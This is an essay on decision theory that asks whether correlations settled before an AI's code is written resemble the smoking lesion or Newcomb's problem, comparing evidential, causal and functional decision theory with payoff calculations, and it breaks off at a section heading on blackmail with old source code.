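# Whether correlations fixed before an AI's code was written are like the smoking lesion

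## What do Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have to do with an AI's code?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that its outcome depends on. For more than fifty years, the field has been divided over cases in which a choice is correlated with an important fact but cannot influence it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous of these cases in 1969 and named it Newcomb's problem, after the physicist who thought of it. Another, the smoking lesion, has nearly the same structure, yet many people who feel sure about both cases give answers that seem inconsistent.

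An AI's choices come from code and training that a designer decided on, and some facts that bear on those choices were already settled when the designer decided. Suppose that, a year before a company starts writing its trading software, an investor forecasts how the software will behave and signs contracts based on the forecast. When the software runs, its choices will tend to match the forecast, but they can't change what the investor predicted or signed. *Design time* is the moment when the designer fixes the code or the training, and an *early correlation* is a statistical link between the AI's choice and a fact already settled at design time. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion suggest opposite answers to whether an early correlation gives the designer a reason to build the AI differently, or the AI a reason to choose differently.

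### Two problems with the same stakes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state both problems with matching figures. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the box can no longer change.

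The smoking lesion, a problem that goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers there still die of lung cancer more often than other people, because a lesion in an artery causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes a similar case from Nozick's own paper, in which a person is deciding whether to go to graduate school and a gene causes both a taste for academic life and a horrible disease in middle age.

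One table holds the payoffs of both problems:

| | Box full, or no cancer | Box empty, or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box, or smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box, or refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The top row pays $1,000 more than the bottom row in each column. But choosing the top row is also a sign that the agent is in the right-hand column, which doesn't include the million.

### The verdicts of three theories

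Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, writes the two rules as formulas that differ in a single term. Let the states S be the possible ways things might already stand (box full, box empty), none of them influenced by the act A, and let V be how much the agent values an outcome. Then:

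EDT: value of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S given A) × V(S and A)

CDT: value of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S) × V(S and A)

An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem reasons that if she one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, it is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes. A CDT agent uses the same probability, p, that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she two-boxes whatever p is.

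The predictor doesn't need to be anywhere near 99% accurate for the two theories to part ways. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The EDT agent one-boxes when R × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, and Neal simplifies this to R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. Nozick thought that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes; Neal expects that many people would still take one. For early correlations the low threshold matters a good deal, since a forecast about software that nobody has written yet may well be poor, and a poor forecast can still divide an EDT agent from a CDT agent. (The threshold does depend on the stakes. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, it rises to 0.55.)

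The lesion problem works the same way. If smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, as it is in the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, refraining has an expected value of $990,000 to an EDT agent and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. She would also refrain if the sign were much weaker, as long as smoking raised her probability of cancer by more than one in a thousand. With these figures, that takes a rise of only about a tenth of a percentage point in the probability that she has the lesion. The CDT agent smokes for the same reason that she two-boxes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the case as what statisticians call confounding, in which a third factor drives both smoking and cancer, so comparing smokers with non-smokers misstates the effect of smoking. In this notation, EDT maximizes average utility among those who in fact perform the act,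 while CDT maximizes the average that would result if an outside intervention made everybody perform it.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes or models that procedure. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other's sum stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two outputs "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours aren't connected in this way, because changing the colour of one would leave the other pink.

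When an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she imagines the prediction changing as well. She therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes. When she imagines smoking, she leaves the cancer as it is, because the disease doesn't depend on any computation of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as switching her between two sets of preferences without her knowledge. In their model, the expected value of smoking is higher than that of not smoking by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion.

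| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, in its simple form | One-box | Refrain |
| CDT | Two-box | Smoke |
| FDT | One-box | Smoke |

FDT's calculation requires knowing which facts depend on the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this is given, and they write that working it out from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. This gap bears directly on AI design. A prediction by someone who has studied the agent clearly depends on the decision function, unlike a lesion. It is harder to tell whether a forecast depends on it if somebody made the forecast before the agent's code existed.

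### Why many people one-box and still smoke

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, gives figures of 21% and 73% for the 48 specialists in decision theory. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarizes every poll that Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein could collect, and it shows that opinion outside philosophy tilts towards one box. The smoking lesion causes far less disagreement. As far as Neal is aware, everyone accepts that the agent should smoke. If that is even roughly right, most people who favour one box in Newcomb's problem also think the agent should smoke in the smoking lesion.

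Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently smoke in the smoking lesion and take only one box in Newcomb's problem. In each problem, something her act doesn't affect has already settled the larger outcome (cancer or the million), and she then decides whether to take a smaller, sure gain (the pleasure of smoking or the thousand). If she smokes because she can't affect whether she gets cancer, she should take both boxes because she can't affect whether she gets the million. Both problems also have a common cause, an earlier factor that produces both the choice and the thing correlated with it, so having one doesn't distinguish them. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is the agent's state of mind when the predictor examined her, which led to the prediction and later to her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*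 treats this way of filling in Newcomb's problem as uncontentious.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One binds her to one-box and takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first, because it raises her chance of getting the million, and decline the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the problems differ even by causal standards, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this is because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

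I think a two-boxer can accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal decision theorists who grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, but who still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are filled. The thought experiment shows that an agent does better by becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. The commitments do little to settle the original dispute, which was whether it is rational to one-box afterwards.

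The forum post *Counterfactuals* offers a more psychological account. To imagine a non-smoker smoking, one need only suppose that the lesion's hormones never reached the brain, and the rest of the story can stay the same. To imagine a one-boxer two-boxing with the same brain, one has to separate a decision from the organ that makes it, which is close to incoherent. People therefore cut the link from lesion to choice but keep the link from brain to choice. The post attributes this partly to convention about what still counts as the same problem. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the intuition alone that the two cases differ.

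### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it forbids smoking. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, so an agent who notices her urge (the "tickle") has already learned whatever smoking would reveal. With the figures above, if the craving is a sure sign of the lesion, she faces a 99% chance of cancer whether she smokes or not. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so an EDT agent smokes. The general idea is called *screening off*. Once the agent knows the cause C, the sign S adds nothing to her evidence about the effect E, or P(E given C and S) = P(E given C). The philosopher Ellery Eells built this into a general defence, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) sets out its central assumption, that a common cause can affect the agent's acts only through her beliefs and desires. If that holds, the same reasoning makes an EDT agent two-box in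 Newcomb's problem. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the idea works in some models of deliberation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he also notes that EDT and CDT may again recommend different acts if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. A forum post, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, accepts the defence for smoking but doubts it for Newcomb's problem, where the prediction concerns the action and not the inclination. The defence also requires a lot of introspection, and critics such as David Lewis have pointed out that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires well enough.

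A lesion might also act on the agent's *decision rule*, the part of her that turns beliefs and desires into a choice, without producing an urge she could notice. In Neal's example, everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion are more likely to reason in the way that leads to smoking. Eells and the philosopher Arif Ahmed both dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the choice between EDT and CDT makes no difference. Neal replies that we can just as well imagine a world where everyone has heard of it. Nothing the agent feels beforehand then settles whether she has the lesion, so her decision gives her new evidence about it. Neal would still smoke, but concedes that these are intuitive judgements which an advocate of EDT might not share.

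This variant is far-fetched for people, but it is the ordinary case for an AI, because a designer writes or trains the AI's decision rule, and whatever influenced the designer may also have influenced the rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares have their own objection to the lesion problem, and it also applies to AI. In a population made up entirely of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. The EDT agent fears a correlation that she could only have learned from people who decide differently from her. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the example. This report uses it as a label for a kind of verdict, but their warning that a correlation found among one sort of agent may not hold for another still applies.

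### Where the code fits in

In the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent exists first, the predictor then examines her, and she chooses last. An early correlation has a different order:

1. Something settles the fact.
2. The designer writes the code, or trains the AI.
3. The AI chooses.

Three kinds of fact can occupy the first place.

- **Forecasts of the developer.** Somebody predicts what a company will build and acts on the prediction, like the investor above. There is no AI to examine yet, so the forecaster has to go by the developer's habits, published views and earlier products. Those same habits later shape the code.
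- **Patterns in training data.** Suppose an AI learns from hospital records in which doctors gave a certain drug mainly to patients who were already dying. In the records, giving the drug goes with death, and it did so before training began. Whether giving the drug is still bad news when the AI is the one prescribing is another matter.
- **Selection.** A funder pays only for projects whose AI it expects to behave in a certain way. The settled fact is then that this AI will exist, and not some other AI or none.

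In all of these cases, a loose causal link is followed by a tight one. The developer's habits influence the code only loosely. We can easily imagine the same developer writing something else, much as we can imagine the lesion's hormones failing to arrive. The code then fixes the choice about as tightly as a brain does. Because early correlations contain a link of each type, the intuition that separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion doesn't clearly settle how to treat them. The thought experiment about commitments is also hard to apply here, because its agent binds herself before the prediction, while a designer who writes a commitment into the code does so after the earlier fact is settled.

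People use "lesion-like" in two senses. The first is a claim about causal structure, that the choice and the fact have a common cause which no present choice affects. The second is a verdict, that the correlation gives no reason to choose differently and the agent should ignore it. The smoking lesion is lesion-like in both senses. Newcomb's problem, as usually told, is lesion-like in structure, but one-boxers deny that it is lesion-like in verdict. They would call the correlation *Newcomb-like*, meaning that it is with a prediction of the choice itself and so gives a reason to choose differently. "Lesion-like" on its own is best kept for the verdict, since people often agree about the structure.

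People dispute whether the common-cause structure always determines the verdict. Causal decision theorists hold that it does. Evidential decision theorists hold that it does only when the agent already knows enough about the common cause that her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Functional decision theorists ask instead whether the settled fact depends on what the decision function outputs. Neal follows causal decision theory throughout. On his view, the agent should take both boxes when the prediction rests on statistics about categories of people, but only one when the predictor simulates her thoughts, because she then cannot tell whether she is the simulation. Sjölander focuses on whether the agent's decision theory itself causally influences the prediction.

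## Can the designer's choice of code change a fact that was settled earlier?

For Sjölander, the comparison between one-boxing and two-boxing depends on one number, which is how much the choice of a decision theory changes the chance of each prediction. He uses a structural equation model, a standard tool of causal statistics in which each variable has an equation listing its direct causes. Setting a variable from outside means replacing its equation with a fixed value. This can change variables downstream of it, but not those upstream.

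### The model

Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has six variables:

- G is the set of background facts a predictor might use, such as the agent's age, sex and education.
- D is the agent's decision theory, which G influences.
- M is the agent's own picture of the situation, including the odds. Both G and D influence it.
- Y is the prediction, 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. G influences it, and D may influence it too.
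- A is the act, 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. It results from D, M and G.
- U is the payoff. If the transparent box holds a small prize x and the opaque box may hold a large prize z, then U = xA + z(1 − Y).

All the variables except U also have an error term, which stands for whatever causes the model leaves out.

There is no arrow from the act A to the prediction Y, because the prediction comes first, and none from Y to A, because the agent doesn't know what was predicted. The two can still be correlated, but only through earlier events.

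The arrow from D to Y is the one that matters. Sjölander includes it because a predictor may pick up on things that a person's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. The arrow would be absent if the predictor used only age, sex and education. Her predictions might still be very accurate, since education may shape people's decision theories, but giving somebody a different decision theory would not change what she predicts.

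Sjölander writes about people, but the model carries over to AI fairly easily. D becomes the decision theory that the designer installs, and G includes the designer's habits and industry fashions. If the forecaster finished her work before D had a value, the timing alone rules out an arrow from D to Y.

### Judging a theory by installing it

Sjölander complains that philosophers often call one decision theory better than another without defining "better". Scoring each theory by its own formula would not help, because each would be judged by a different standard, and the formulas rate acts rather than theories. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt a decision theory d, perhaps through education or regulation, and who wants the highest average payoff. He writes this average as E(U(d)), the expected payoff if something outside the model set the decision theory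 D to d.

A designer is in the same position but has far more control, because a designer can build an agent that follows a theory, while education might only nudge people towards one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same question about an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime, and points out that the answer depends on the environment. If somebody is set to punish agents that use FDT, the engineer would be wise not to build one. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. He doesn't mind that it would two-box, because Newcomb problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

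Schwarz also distinguishes the engineer's question of what is worth building, which E(U(d)) measures, from the question of which act is rational. Two-boxers who would cultivate a one-boxing disposition ahead of time make a similar distinction.

By this measure the smoking lesion is an easy case, because an agent's decision theory affects her payoff only through what she does. Sjölander proves that in such cases CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everybody perform the same act, provided agents have correct beliefs about the population. The proof still holds if the lesion influences the decision theory itself, which is the variant that Neal defends against Eells and Ahmed. Setting D from outside breaks the link between the lesion and the decision theory, but it doesn't change who has the lesion. A policy-maker who installed a non-smoking rule in the whole population would therefore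 deprive people of the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer.

### When two-boxing code does better

In Newcomb's problem the decision theory can affect the payoff in two ways, through the act and through the prediction. The average payoff under a theory d is therefore

E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(two-boxing prediction under d))

CDT always two-boxes. Write p₂ for the chance of a two-boxing prediction when the installed theory is CDT, and the average payoff is x + z(1 − p₂). EDT one-boxes as long as the predictor is accurate enough. Write p₁ for the chance of a two-boxing prediction when the installed theory is EDT, and the average payoff is z(1 − p₁). Now let Δ = p₂ − p₁, the amount by which installing the two-boxing theory instead of the one-boxing theory raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves x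 − zΔ, so two-boxing does better exactly when

Δ < x/z

The derivation assumes that agents have the odds right and that two theories which always recommend the same act lead to the same chance of a two-boxing prediction. Given the second assumption, the result covers any theory that always one-boxes or always two-boxes, so a designer can ignore which theory the agent uses and look only at what the code will do. That assumption would fail if someone like Schwarz's punisher, who cares which theory an agent uses, treated an FDT agent and an EDT agent differently even though both one-box.

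An EDT agent uses the same threshold but compares a different quantity with it. She one-boxes when P(Y = 1 given A = 1) − P(Y = 1 given A = 0) is greater than x/z. This correlation measures how much more often two-boxers than one-boxers were predicted to two-box. For a predictor with accuracy R, it equals 2R − 1, which gives the familiar condition R > 0.5005 when x/z is 0.001. Δ is the effect of installing one decision theory instead of the other. It equals the correlation if the correlation comes entirely from the predictor detecting the decision theory, but it is zero if the correlation comes entirely from background facts, however strong the correlation is.

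Sjölander shows that the best code sometimes randomizes. Suppose the code two-boxes with probability p, and the chance of a two-boxing prediction rises with p. If the best p is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of that curve at p equals x/z. In Neal's example, the predictor runs three simulations of a participant who randomizes, then predicts the majority choice. The participant does best by two-boxing about once in 6,000 times, because a single two-boxing simulation doesn't change the majority. This earns only eight cents more on average than always one-boxing, so a designer can usually ignore the option.

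### Two forecasts with the same track record

Take the usual prizes, $1,000 and $1,000,000, so that x/z is 0.001.

In the first case, the predictor reads the finished code and is right 99% of the time. It predicts two-boxing 1% of the time when the code one-boxes and 99% of the time when the code two-boxes, so Δ is 0.98. One-boxing code earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing code earns $11,000, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

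In the second case, a forecaster has either filled the box or left it empty, with even odds, before anyone writes the code. Neither kind of code can change whether the box is full, so Δ is 0. One-boxing code earns an average of $500,000 and two-boxing code $501,000. The $1,000 gap doesn't depend on the even odds. If the designer thinks the box is 99% likely to be full, the averages become $990,000 and $991,000.

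Two intermediate cases show how small an effect it takes to change the answer:

| Forecast | Chance of a full box with one-boxing code | Chance with two-boxing code | Δ | One-boxing code earns | Two-boxing code earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code, 99% accurate | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Reads the code, 51% accurate | 51% | 49% | 0.02 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| Reads the code, 50.05% accurate | 50.05% | 49.95% | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
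| Fixed before the code, even odds | 50% | 50% | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The forecaster in the bottom row could have just as good a record as the reader in the top row. Suppose half of all developers habitually write one-boxing code and half write two-boxing code, and a forecaster who studies their habits is right 99% of the time. As long as the developers follow their habits, one-boxing AIs earn $990,000 on average and two-boxing AIs earn $11,000, the same as if she had read the code. Now suppose that after the forecaster has made her predictions, a regulator orders all developers to install the same rule. The average becomes $500,000 if the rule is to one-box and $501,000 if it is to two-box.

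A designer could not work out which of these forecasters she is dealing with from a long list of past forecasts and choices. She would need to know what the forecaster looked at and when, or run an experiment. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe a suitable experiment. Their causal graphs include a variable for the agent's decision rule, much like Sjölander's D, and they suggest measuring its effects by assigning rules to agents at random and recording what the agents get. With the forecaster who studies habits, two-boxers in the experiment would get $1,000 more on average than one-boxers, whereas in the ordinary records one-boxers get $979,000 more.

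An EDT agent that relied on the ordinary records would still one-box after the regulator's order, and would lose $1,000 by doing so. If it knew the order was unrelated to the forecast, it would no longer treat its own choice as evidence about the box, and it would also two-box.

The philosopher John Pollock describes a case in which a gene inclines people towards one box or two and the predictor bases its prediction on the gene. If the two versions of the gene are equally common, Pollock says, well-informed people who two-box will receive $501,000 on average. Neal objects that people who can expect $501,000 from two-boxing are not in Newcomb's problem, because the problem requires them to believe that two-boxing will probably leave them with $1,000. A designer who is sure that her choice of code is unconnected with an earlier forecast is not in Newcomb's problem either.

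### Cavalcanti's company

The idea of judging decision theories from a designer's position is older than Sjölander's model. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, the physicist Cavalcanti (2009) imagines a company deciding whether its AI agents should use causal or evidential decision theory (which he calls Bayesian). The agents may end up in Newcomb problems, because running a second copy of a program on the same inputs is enough to predict it. Cavalcanti thinks the company should clearly choose the evidential theory.

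With a perfect copy, Δ is 1, so an AI with one-boxing code gets $1,000,000 and one with two-boxing code gets $1,000. Such copying is realistic, at least for an AI isolated from the outside world. Neal notes that digital computers are designed to allow exact duplication, and that a predictor could run the duplicate on a faster machine and have a perfect prediction before the original starts deliberating. Oesterheld (2019) also notes that copyable source code makes Newcomb's problem easy to set up, so differences between decision theories may show up more often with AI than in human life.

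But the example gives the company no reason to use evidential reasoning itself. Its choice of code comes before the copy runs and causes the copy's output, so a company that cares only about causal effects would also install one-boxing code. The conclusion also depends on timing, because the predictor can't run a copy of a program that doesn't exist yet. If the predictor had to work from the company's habits before the code was written, Cavalcanti's company would be in the bottom row of the table and would do $1,000 better with the causal theory.

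Cavalcanti considers one way to block his conclusion. An AI might have access to its own algorithm and work out in advance what the predictor must have predicted. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about the box, as in the tickle defence. Cavalcanti replies that such an AI would not do any better. It would just never face a Newcomb problem, since it would not believe the probabilities that define one. This doesn't help the company much. If an evidential AI reads its own code, decides that the contents of the box are a known fact and takes both boxes, the predictor's copy does the same, so the predictor foresees the choice and the AI leaves with $1,000.

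### Before the code, but not before the designer

Δ can be nonzero even when a forecast is older than the code, because the designer was usually around before the code was. Her company may have announced its plans, built up a reputation or sold earlier products, and any of these could have caused the forecast.

Suppose a company announces that its next AI will one-box. A forecaster then fills the box or leaves it empty, and the programmers start work a year later. The announcement raises the chance of a full box from 50% to 80%, which is worth $300,000 to the company on average. That effect has already happened by the time the programmers start. One-boxing code would now earn $800,000 on average and two-boxing code $801,000.

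So the fact that the company caused the forecast doesn't by itself give the programmers a reason to write one-boxing code. It gave the company a reason to make the announcement, and perhaps to break its word afterwards. Forecasters can anticipate this and will discount an announcement unless something, such as a contract with heavy penalties, makes the company likely to keep it. With such a contract, the company settles the announcement and the code in one decision. It can promise one-boxing and deliver it, with an expected payoff of $800,000, or promise nothing and write two-boxing code, with an expected payoff of $501,000. For that decision Δ is 0.3, even though the forecast comes a year before the first line of code.

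The same forecast can therefore have a Δ of 0.3 for a board of directors and a Δ of 0 for the programmers they later hire. Sjölander's threshold must be defined for a particular decision at a particular time, and "the designer" may be several people making several decisions. A reader commenting on the forum post *Can you control the past* suggests a practice that applies here, which is to set aside time now to think about hypothetical cases and work out which commitments you would like to make before any of them happens.

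Earlier products can have a similar effect, because a forecaster who has heard no announcement can look at how the company's last AI behaved. That AI's code then helps cause the present forecast, and the code the company writes today will help cause the next one. Neal excludes this from Newcomb's problem by stipulating that participants have no motive to influence predictions in later rounds, which probably means that nobody can play twice. A company with a line of products doesn't normally meet that condition. If the stakes stay the same and two-boxing today lowers the chance of a full box next time by more than one in a thousand, the company does better to write one-boxing code, even though that code can't change what is in today's box.

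The forecaster might also change her mind. In Neal's version of the problem, the participant has plenty of time to think after the predictor has permanently filled the boxes. Neal calls this crucial, since anything the participant thinks beforehand might influence the prediction. For an AI, then, the date when the payoff becomes irrevocable matters much more than the date when somebody first formed an opinion.

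Suppose an investor forms a view of a company's trading software in March, before there is any code, and signs contracts in December. The company finishes the code in October. If there is a probability r that the investor tests the software before signing and replaces her old forecast with one that is 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98 × r. One-boxing code is then better as soon as r is greater than about one in 980. The early date of a forecast is thus rather weak evidence that Δ is below the threshold, at least when the large prize is a thousand times the small one. (A designer who doesn't know when the forecaster made up her mind has to average over the possible dates in much the same way.)

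### Does the designer's choice have to be uncaused?

An obvious objection is that no real designer sets D from outside the model. Her choice depends on her habits, her budget and the papers that everyone in her field reads. These are among the background facts in G, and the forecaster may have studied them. When Sjölander deletes the equation for D, he removes G's influence on the decision theory, so he can seem to assume a designer whose choice has no causes.

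An intervention requires less than that. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* gives the example of an experiment in which the experimenter pays people in the treatment group to take something that people outside the experiment take out of a general concern for their health. The payment is an ordinary cause, but it counts as an intervention because it is statistically independent of how much people care about their health. Similarly, a designer's choice can have any number of causes and still count as an intervention, as long as those causes are independent of whatever the forecaster relied on.

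Physicists testing quantum mechanics similarly assume that an experimenter's choice of measurement is independent of the hidden properties of the particles. Cavalcanti explains that this seems justified because the choice could be based on almost anything, even the intensity of the cosmic background radiation. He adds that the choice and the properties could be correlated without backwards causation if they had a common cause. In physics, that would require a conspiracy among unrelated events, which few people believe in, but a forecaster who knows the designer well would be enough in the AI industry.

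For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues require that whoever assigns the actions or rules in their experiments be an outsider to the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. A regulator's unexpected order meets this condition, and so does a designer who picks the decision theory by tossing a coin after the forecast. A designer who does what she has always done may well not meet it.

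The failure doesn't make Δ any larger, however. In Sjölander's model D ordinarily has causes, and E(U(d)) describes what would happen if D were different, whether or not anybody is free to change it. If the forecaster finished before the code existed and nothing led her to revise, the forecast would have been the same with different code, however predictable the designer was. (Δ counts only physical effects here. A functional decision theorist may say that the forecast also depends logically on the code's output.) Predictability does change the evidence. A designer whose habits the forecaster has studied learns, on choosing two-boxing code, that the box is probably empty, just as a participant in Newcomb's problem does when she reaches for both boxes. A causal designer will ignore this evidence and take the extra $1,000, while an evidential designer will count it against two-boxing code,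 because the forecast was in effect a prediction of her own decision.

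## What would a designer who counts only causal effects build?

A designer who uses CDT doesn't have to choose between code that always one-boxes and code that always two-boxes. The AI can check when the predictor made the prediction and then decide. The table adds such code to the earlier comparison between a predictor who reads the finished code with 99% accuracy and a forecaster who settled the box, at even odds, before the code existed:

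| Code | Prediction from the finished code | Prediction from before the code |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Always two-boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| One-boxes only if the prediction came from the finished code | $990,000 | $501,000 |

The code in the bottom row does at least as well as the others in both columns, so a CDT designer would build it. The design is still odd, because the AI gives up the $1,000 in one case and takes it in the other, even though in both cases it can no longer change what is in the box when it chooses.

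### Son-of-CDT

Most discussion of this design concerns a CDT agent that rewrites itself, rather than a human designer. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft guide to the family of theories that includes FDT, describes a CDT agent that becomes able to change its own code at seven in the morning. At nine, a predictor will use a scan of the agent from either six or eight o'clock to predict its choice in Newcomb's problem. What the agent does at seven can influence the eight o'clock scan, so it wants its future self to one-box if the predictor used that scan. It can't influence the six o'clock scan, so it wants its future self to two-box if the predictor used that one. The difference doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, since a predictor with the six o'clock scan may foresee the rewriting perfectly.

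Logical decision theorists call the resulting algorithm *son-of-CDT*. According to Arbital, it generally follows logical decision theory for correlations that formed after seven o'clock and CDT for those that formed before.

The clock time is shorthand for a causal condition. Arbital's *Son of CDT* states that the new agent one-boxes only if the predictor's knowledge of it is causally downstream of the moment when the CDT agent wrote its code. Suppose a predictor examines the old agent at six, before the code is written, then works out what kind of successor it would build and announces a prediction at noon. The successor two-boxes, because the prediction rests entirely on what the predictor learned at six. Similarly, a forecast about a company's AI could come out after the AI's release and still count as early if it relied only on information from before the code existed.

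Later generations of the agent keep the original cut-off. Suppose the agent written at seven builds a replacement at noon. If the replacement had a cut-off of noon, it would two-box against a predictor who had examined its parent at ten. That predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. The parent's code is meant to do as well as possible from the standpoint of seven o'clock, so the parent sets its replacement's cut-off at seven too.

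Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same result with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent that is about to play against a copy of itself should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, since the copy will then cooperate too and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, and both copies can rewrite themselves afterwards, neither will, because each treats the other's decision as fixed and gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does.

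Soares and Fallenstein think the copies are making a mistake. But they agree with CDT that an outsider who can change one agent's code after the copying and before the game should reprogram it to defect. Nothing in the game mirrors her decision, so the other player's move stays the same. A designer who writes code after a forecast that had nothing to do with her is in much the same position, which suggests that even critics of CDT could accept a dated exception in her case.

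An AI that always one-boxes might seem simpler to build, and it would end up with more money than an AI with an exception, because accurate predictors would have filled its boxes. A CDT designer can count that money only if launching the AI causes the predictor to look again. If the predictor has finished, the only causal effect of always one-boxing is to leave $1,000 behind.

### The argument about seven o'clock

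In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post about a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky claims that a CDT agent able to modify itself would turn into "a crippled and inelegant form" of his theory. The inelegant part is the exception for early predictions, and commenters argued at length about whether a CDT agent would write that exception.

A sceptic pointed out that at seven o'clock the agent is choosing between two programs, not taking boxes. One program is plain timeless decision theory, and the other adds a clause telling the agent to return to the old algorithm if it learns that the prediction was made before seven. The sceptic saw no reason for the clause, even by the standards of CDT, because a good predictor who looked at the code at 6:59 would already know that the agent was about to rewrite itself and one-box from then on.

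The clause earns an extra $1,000 whenever it applies. If the predictor looked before seven, rewriting the code doesn't affect whether the opaque box is full, and code with the clause also collects the transparent box. A CDT agent doesn't reason that the predictor knows the agent will change its code. An agent that reasoned this way wouldn't be using CDT, and would have one-boxed without any rewriting.

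The two sides never agreed, but there was a clear diagnosis of why. Standard CDT has no rules for self-modification, so somebody has to add them. The sceptic assumed that the old algorithm picks a new one and then leaves later decisions to it. The other side assumed that the old algorithm may fix each later decision separately, or "micromanage" the new one. The diagnosis came with a concession that micromanaging is arguably truer to the spirit of CDT, even if it gives worse results.

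Suppose the designer has to choose a single rule for every Newcomb problem the AI will ever face, regardless of when the prediction was made. On average, one-boxing earns $979,000 more than two-boxing when the predictor read the finished code, and $1,000 less when the prediction came earlier. If more than about one problem in 980 involves a predictor who read the code, one-boxing is the better rule, and a CDT designer under this restriction builds the plain one-boxer that the sceptic expected.

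But the sceptic had offered the agent a choice between code with the clause and code without it, and causal reasoning favours the clause. If one problem in a hundred involves an early prediction, the clause is worth an average of $10 per problem. A sensible designer might still leave it out, because it complicates the code and a single misread date could cost $979,000. Those are engineering reasons, and CDT itself gives her no reason to omit the clause if she can fix each decision separately.

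### Blackmail with old source code

Soares and Fallenstein describe a situation in which the exception is expensive, although in Newcomb's problem it looks like a harmless way to gain an extra thousand dollars.

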